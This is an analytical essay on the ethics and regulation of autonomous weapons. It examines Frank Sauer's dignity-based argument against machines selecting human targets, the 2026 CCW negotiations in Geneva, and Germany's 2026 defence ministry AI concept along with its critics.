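The argument about escalation would not rule out a single machine that kills a single soldier far from any crisis. Sauer objects to such a machine on grounds of human dignity. The usual objection is that it cannot tell civilians from combatants, and he agrees that current technology can't do so reliably. In the interview he mentions an automated gun turret from the Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov, which would almost certainly not recognise that a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender.

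Rosert and Sauer nevertheless advise campaigners not to rest their case on this objection, since better software could undo it. The objection also implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe, for instance in a "kill box" that nobody else can enter. They reject this because soldiers have dignity as well. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Every person, including a soldier in war, has a dignity that forbids others to treat them as a mere object.
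2. Software that selects a person as a target processes them as a data point and has no conception of what it means to take a life.
3. People who leave the decision to kill to such software therefore treat the victim as an object.
4. No military advantage can justify treating a person in this way, and neither can a saving of other lives.

Better sensors would not affect any of these steps, so the argument avoids the weakness that Rosert and Sauer found in the usual objection. Critics object that "dignity" has several meanings and no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer reply that the law of war already depends on vague concepts such as proportionality. That is true, but soldiers and courts have had decades to work out what proportionality requires in particular cases.

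The third step is the most doubtful. A bullet has no conception of death either, so the wrong must lie in what people do when they hand over the decision. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) sets out Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn's reasoning for this view. They accept that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but argue that programming one to kill a human means abandoning the concept of human dignity. An opponent can answer that the commander who sends out the machine has also decided to kill, only in more general terms.

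Sauer supports the argument with a 2006 judgement in which the German Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft. The court held that the state would have used the passengers as mere instruments to save people on the ground. The case supports the fourth step, since the court refused to trade some lives for others. It gives less support to the third, because humans would have made the decision under that law, and so a human decision does not guarantee respect for dignity. The passengers were also innocent people rather than enemy soldiers.

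### Death by algorithm and death by artillery

Comparing the machine with artillery makes the doubts clearer. A gun crew fires at coordinates several kilometres away and never sees the people it kills. The shell cannot recognise a human being, yet few people think that artillery as such violates dignity.

Rosert and Sauer respond to the general objection that the dead are equally dead whoever kills them, though they do not discuss artillery. They agree with the philosopher Peter Asaro that a death is arbitrary if there is no intentional and meaningful decision behind it. They add that killing should weigh on somebody's conscience, and that a society where it no longer does may lose touch with its humanitarian norms.

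A gun crew can meet this standard because somebody decided to fire at that place and time and has to live with the result. An autonomous drone that searches a province for soldiers meets it less easily, because nobody decided on any particular attack. But the difference is one of degree, since a barrage fired blindly across a wide area may involve less thought about its victims than a drone launched at a single known position. If the quality of the human decision is what counts, some artillery fire should trouble Sauer as well. The claim about society is also a prediction about consequences, and it would be wrong if the officers who launch autonomous weapons felt as responsible as gunners do.

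Other writers object to such weapons on different grounds. *Virtues and rules in war* (2025) discusses the view that soldiers may harm each other because each accepts a risk from the other. On this view, a state that kills without exposing its own people to danger upsets that balance. The objection would apply equally to a drone that a human pilots from another continent, so it cannot replace Sauer's argument, which depends on who makes the decision.

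Sauer allows an exception that makes his own rule harder to maintain. If many anti-ship missiles, and possibly crewed aircraft, attacked the frigate at once, its crew might survive only by letting the system fire. He writes that inadvertently endangering a pilot in this way could be acceptable "ex post", which sounds more like an excuse after the event than permission beforehand. He would not extend this exception to a commander who weighs lives against each other and deliberately chooses algorithmic killing. The distinction works if the crew expected only missiles, but if they knew pilots were among the attackers, the danger was foreseeable and is hard to call inadvertent.

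### Machines that never panic

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, is the best-known advocate of the opposite view. As Sauer summarises the argument, machines feel no fear, fatigue or desire for revenge. Because they have no instinct for self-preservation, they can hold their fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, and they may one day distinguish civilians from combatants better than people do. War would then become more humane and more lawful.

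Sauer answers that machines cannot do this today and that nobody yet knows whether they will. But his objection from dignity holds even if Arkin turns out to be right. Heyns (2017) takes the same position on the hardest case, in which autonomous weapons clearly target better than humans and could save many lives. Christof Heyns had raised the dignity objection at the United Nations in 2013 as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions.

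Suppose that soldiers would mistakenly kill ten civilians in a hundred attacks, and machines only two. Eight more civilians would then die under Sauer's rule, and they had dignity too. He can consistently reply that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, but he doesn't explain why the civilians should be the ones to suffer for that principle. Many of these deaths might be avoided if a human chose every target and software could only block a shot, for example when it detected a child nearby. The machine would then prevent some of the mistakes that worry Arkin without ever selecting anyone to kill. This arrangement gives up the speed that militaries want, so it would not satisfy everyone who cites Arkin.

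Sauer also values the dignity argument because it persuades people. Surveys he cites found that worldwide opposition to autonomous weapons was 56 per cent in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2018, and he attributes this opposition mainly to a sense that such killing crosses a moral line. The argument's popularity doesn't make it sound, and the polls predate the war in Ukraine, but diplomats have taken up similar language. Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* quotes a joint appeal that describes the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that we must not cross".

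### Whether Ukraine changed his mind

In 2017 Altmann and Sauer called for a "bright red line" against weapons that take life-and-death decisions out of human hands. Six years later, Sauer wrote in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen* that autonomy is neither new nor problematic in itself and that the German armed forces should continue to use it. The war may not explain this change.

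The dates don't support that explanation very well. Sauer had already given up the word "ban" by 2020. In the interview from before the invasion, he said that humans could "confidently" leave the interception of fast projectiles to a machine, but should decide on any planned attack that may cost lives. In the 2023 essay, he applies the same rule but puts more emphasis on what it permits. In *Uncrewed systems* (2022), a Metis study he wrote four months into the war, he says that the fighting "once more highlights" the importance of uncrewed systems, which suggests that the war confirmed what he already thought.

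Sauer's 2026 publications continue older themes. His *List of Publications* includes a newspaper article from that May titled "War has gotten faster and deadlier". His essay on the lethality of weapons appeared in Zeitschrift für Politik, *Volume 73 (2026), Issue 2*. According to its abstract, humanity has pushed the relationship between a weapon's destructive effect and the risk to its user to both its maximum and its minimum. He and Altmann had already warned in 2017 that governments attack more readily if they don't endanger their own soldiers.

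The clearest change in Sauer's position since the invasion is that he approved of the AI-assisted anti-tank mine in 2024. But the dignity argument, as he and Rosert stated it in 2019, would forbid a machine from selecting a vehicle with people inside.

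## The two-tier proposal in Geneva and the German rules of 2026

Sauer could approve of the AI-assisted mine because it targets vehicles, not people. Several proposals for new law make a similar distinction. Their two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armed forces may use the rest. This would give supporters of a ban and supporters of a positive obligation each part of what they want, but much depends on what each tier covers.

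### Where each version draws the line

The ICRC set out the best-known version in 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as any designed or used to apply force against people. It would limit the others. States might allow them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or missiles, and only where there are no civilians. Further limits on area, duration and scale would let a commander judge a specific attack, and operators would have to be able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. Under these rules, Phalanx could keep intercepting missiles on the open sea, but a drone that finds and attacks soldiers on its own would be illegal even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

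In its 2020 treaty elements, Stop Killer Robots starts from a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force and derives the prohibitions from it. States would ban weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and could also ban weapons that select people as targets using data such as weight, heat or sound.

In his three theses of 2023, Sauer presents the same structure as policy for the German armed forces, with two "guardrails". The first requires the forces to keep effective human control over their weapons, through design and during use, which is iPRAW's formula. Under the second, Germany would give up systems that cannot ensure such control. It would also give up systems aimed specifically and exclusively at people, for example by recognising faces, body temperature or gait.

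The word "exclusively" makes this narrower than the ICRC's prohibition. A loitering munition that recognises both trucks and soldiers is not aimed exclusively at people, so that part of the second guardrail does not exclude it. The ICRC's version would forbid its use against soldiers, whereas Sauer would have to rely on his general requirement of control. He applies that requirement strictly to infantry who use a loitering munition in a city, saying that a human must both select and engage the target. Unlike the ICRC's rule, however, that conclusion depends on the setting.

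Both versions treat a tank as an object although people sit inside it, which explains how Sauer could accept the mine a year later.

The ICRC would write limits on area and duration into the law, whereas Sauer leaves such details to the "tactics, techniques and procedures" that armed forces draw up for each kind of operation, whether by a frigate or an infantry platoon. Officers can adapt these to new weapons far more quickly than diplomats can amend a treaty. But armed forces keep many of their procedures secret, so other states could not easily tell whether Germany controlled its weapons well.

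### What states agreed in 2026

Earlier talks in Geneva had produced only soft results. In 2019 the CCW's members adopted eleven guiding principles and asked their expert group to work on "aspects of the normative and operational framework". Sauer noted at the time that the German government even called the principles a "politically binding regulation", while Russia maintained that existing law was enough.

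On 25 August 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged states to start negotiating a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions. *UN und Rotes Kreuz dringen auf Regeln für autonome Waffensysteme* (Wiegold, 2026) reports that the two organisations said there was no confirmed case of a fully autonomous system killing people without human involvement. They declined to comment on a New York Times report from the day before about a possible case in the war in Ukraine. Laurent Gisel, of the ICRC's legal division, said that armed forces had so far used such systems against military objects. If so, a prohibition on targeting people would still come before the practice was established, as the ban on blinding lasers did. A prohibition would probably be much harder to agree on once several armies relied on such weapons.

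The expert group held its last session under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September and adopted a non-binding text by consensus early the next morning. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, reports that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording into the night, and that the United States wanted leeway above all on how people exercise judgement. Fersen writes for a political group that wants every step of an attack in human hands, but the account draws on Reuters, which quoted Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots. She said that changes in the last hours had considerably diluted three years of work and weakened both the definition of an autonomous weapon and the measures to protect civilians.

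Sauer had called the search for a definition a false start, yet states still argued over one on the last night. They had a reason to, since a narrower definition reduces what both tiers cover. The argument over judgement matters because an officer can exercise judgement before launching a weapon and have no means of influencing it afterwards, whereas control implies that somebody still can.

The CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November. *Maschine am Abzug* (Rohrbach, 2026) presented it as perhaps the last chance to prohibit automated killing. On 21 November the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Delegates had deleted the verb "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which names the two tiers and closely follows the convention's full title.

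An "instrument" can be a treaty protocol or a political declaration, so the decision leaves open whether the result will be binding. The expert group's task is now to produce the instrument itself, rather than elements of one as under its previous mandate. This is a small step forward, and every member keeps its veto. Sauer had expected little more. In 2023 he considered it "more than unlikely" that the United Nations would soon agree on guardrails that the permanent members of the Security Council would support.

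### National rules first

Sauer concluded from the deadlock that Germany should stop waiting for the Geneva talks and regulate its own weapons first, which would give it more credibility when it argued for an international agreement. He made this case in 2022 with Vanessa Vohs, a regular co-author, in an article he lists as "Germany Needs a National Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems", and developed it in the three theses the following year.

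Germany had little policy on autonomy in weapons at that point. Three successive coalition agreements had rejected weapons outside human control, but only in single sentences or short passages. The Pentagon's directive on the subject dated from 2012, and France had adopted the report of a defence ministry ethics commission as its guideline. Some German military papers discussed autonomy, but with definitions that Sauer considered out of date. He argued that the lack of a developed policy made it harder to reassure critics at home and to develop weapons jointly with allies. The Future Combat Air System, for instance, is a project with France and Spain, and the partners need common standards for designing and certifying it.

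His first thesis is that experts already agree on the functional approach and have stopped looking for criteria that define an autonomous weapon. The second is that the form of regulation, the two guardrails, is clear. The third is that Germany would suffer no military disadvantage. Sauer writes that the German forces do not want autonomous anti-personnel weapons anyway and could use all other systems against military targets under human control.

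He adds that machines handle unfamiliar situations badly, which gives soldiers a selfish reason to keep control. He cites self-driving cars that missed stop signs altered with a little reflective tape, and image-recognition software that mistook turtles for rifles. Infantry might not want to leave target selection entirely to a munition flying above them that can make such mistakes.

The argument about allies is the most convincing. The dispute over the definition in September 2026 showed that the first thesis overstates the agreement. The third is true only as long as the armed forces see no use for autonomous fire against people, and the defence ministry has since given an example that casts doubt on this.

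### Control without interaction

In November 2025 the German defence ministry was planning an AI concept (KI-Konzeption) to clarify how far weapons may operate without human control, according to Table.Briefings' *AI in weapon systems* (2025). The concept took effect on 9 April 2026. The press had the ministry's guidelines by 29 May, as Table.Briefings' *AI guidelines* (2026) shows, and a public version was available by August.

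In July, Sauer published "Finally: Proper Rules for Dealing with Weapon Autonomy" in a Tagesspiegel briefing and, with Vohs, "Bye bye, human in the loop: (Finally) new rules for weapon autonomy" in the journal Internationale Politik. Neither title names the document that contains the new rules, but given the dates and the subject, it is probably the KI-Konzeption. The titles show that Sauer welcomed the rules and was glad, or at least not sorry, to see the "human in the loop" go, a phrase that usually means a person has to act before each attack.

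The public version, BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), explicitly abandons that requirement and distinguishes human control from human interaction. People take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires them to. How much they must do depends on the operation. Less may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

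This is almost the contrast Sauer had drawn between the frigate and the infantry's loitering munition, but the ministry's mention of air combat goes further than his frigate example. Unlike a missile, a fighter aircraft usually has a pilot, and distance from civilians does not protect the pilot. Sauer's third thesis would allow such a target as long as people keep control, but the rule his task force proposed in 2018 would not.

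The ministry also lists what people must do to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase from a declaration that Germany joined in Paris in 2025. They must have suitable training and understand how the weapon works and how its surroundings affect it. They must be able to assess and monitor its reliability, and they must set its rules of engagement. For each mission, they must define the aim, the types of target, the duration and the area. They must also review the weapon's legality before the forces adopt it, keep it within a responsible chain of command, and answer for its use and any violation of the law. Germany and France want all members of the CCW to commit to these requirements.

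The ministry's list covers two of Sauer's three criteria. Its requirements for understanding, testing and mission limits address foreseeability, and its requirement that somebody bear responsibility addresses traceability. Administrability, the ability to retake control at any point, is missing. The list requires people to monitor the weapon's reliability but does not mention stopping it. The ministry introduces the list with "among other things", so it may well expect people to be able to stop its weapons. But a standard that Germany wants other states to adopt should include this criterion. The Bundestag research paper *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) does include it, with monitoring and effective means of intervention among its criteria for human control. The paper also devotes separate sections to swarms and to weapons that have lost their data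 link.

Germany's definition of LAWS fits Sauer's approach less well. BMVg, which agreed the wording with the Foreign Office, defines a LAWS as a weapon meant primarily to use lethal force against people alone. The weapon must also perceive its surroundings and its own internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate and learn, all without any human influence or control. A drone with fixed software that recognises and attacks soldiers falls outside the definition because it does not learn. Any weapon for which a human has chosen the search area arguably falls outside it too.

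Sauer had written three years earlier that serious discussion had abandoned such lists. The list has practical consequences, because the ministry names LAWS when it describes Germany's participation in international efforts to regulate or outlaw weapons. If the definition determined what belongs in the prohibited tier, that tier would be nearly empty. The section on human control does not make up for this, since it leaves out Sauer's proposal to give up weapons aimed exclusively at people.

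Two other passages make the standard less firm than the binding one Sauer calls for. The document is meant to enable the responsible use of AI without substantially restricting or delaying it. It also includes an instruction to take account of "changes in normative preferences" during crises and conflicts. Opinions about acceptable weapons do shift in wartime, but a rule that shifts with them gives soldiers and civilians the least protection during war, when they need it most.

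### Attack boats and suppressive fire

When the German investigative newsroom Correctiv asked about the concept, the ministry gave two examples of weapons acting on their own (Eckert 2026, *Autonome Waffen*). In the first, a ship's defence system engages incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself after a human has released it. In the second, a weapon lays down suppressive fire on enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers, without further human interaction.

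The first example resembles Sauer's frigate except that it includes boats. An attack boat may have a crew, and it leaves the defenders more time: at 40 knots it needs about four minutes to cover five kilometres, while a missile flying just below the speed of sound needs less than twenty seconds. A sailor can look at a single boat and decide whether to fire, so on Sauer's reasoning the captain should be able to release the system against missiles without also releasing it against boats. The ministry has a better case when a dozen boats approach together, because they would be harder to handle.

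Suppressive fire is meant to keep enemy soldiers under cover so that they cannot shoot. It does not have to hit anyone, but it is aimed at places where people are. Whether it meets Sauer's standard depends on who chooses those places, which the ministry does not specify in its example.

If an officer marks a position and the machine only keeps firing at it, a human has selected the target. This resembles artillery, and Sauer could accept it if the officer knows what is there and can stop the fire. If the machine locates positions itself, perhaps from muzzle flashes, it selects the people in them. iPRAW's example of a system that fires back at the source of an attack applies here, so somebody has to understand the situation at each source before the weapon shoots. In a town, a family may be sheltering in the room next to the shooter. The isolated soldiers may also be shooting from nearby,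 and software that cannot distinguish their muzzle flashes from the enemy's would fire on the soldiers it was supposed to save.

In 2023 Sauer objected to delegating life-and-death decisions to algorithms "beyond contexts of self-defence". The ministry could appeal to that exception, since soldiers cut off by the enemy are defending themselves. But his example of self-defence is a ship shooting down missiles. If the exception also covered fire at enemy infantry, it could cover much of land warfare, because troops in contact with an enemy can nearly always claim to be protecting themselves or each other. The exception therefore has to be limited to incoming weapons for his rule about people to have any real effect.

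### The critics

Eckert reads the concept as a retreat. In 2020 the German government told parliament that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon, including any lethal force. Eckert writes that a weapon may now act by itself as long as a human takes part somewhere in the chain. The ministry insists that the decision to use military force stays with people, but it would not tell Correctiv which steps of the targeting cycle a human must perform. Eckert also reports that Germany argued in Geneva that permanent, direct human control is unnecessary.

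Sauer's reasoning answers part of this. When the government gave its answer in 2020, the German forces were already using Patriot, which can fire by itself. A rule that required a person to act each time a weapon fired would have been broken from the start or would have disarmed the air defences. "Somewhere in the chain" also understates the concept, which requires people to set the target types, area and duration of each mission.

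Eckert is right on the main point by Sauer's own test, which was that regulation should settle who or what performs which function, when and where. The public version says that the answer varies and names some settings in which people may do less, but it doesn't assign any step of the targeting cycle to a human in any of them. Military procedures may do so later, but until the ministry explains them, outsiders have to rely on its assurance that the control is real.

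Ralf Stegner, a member of parliament for the Social Democrats, the defence minister's party, also called for clearer rules in response to the concept, according to *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen* (2026). In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, a legal analysis published during the Review Conference, Marxsen (2026) finds that human control still needs a more precise definition and wants Germany to work hard for international regulation.

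Marxsen and Sauer both want an international agreement, and Sauer regarded national rules as the way to get one. Germany now has rules it can cite, and the parameters it drew up with France are more concrete than anything in the November decision. But a government that argues for flexibility at home will find it hard to argue for strict limits abroad. Germany could start by adding two items that Sauer had already put in writing to its own list: a duty to be able to stop the weapon and a ban on systems that hunt people.
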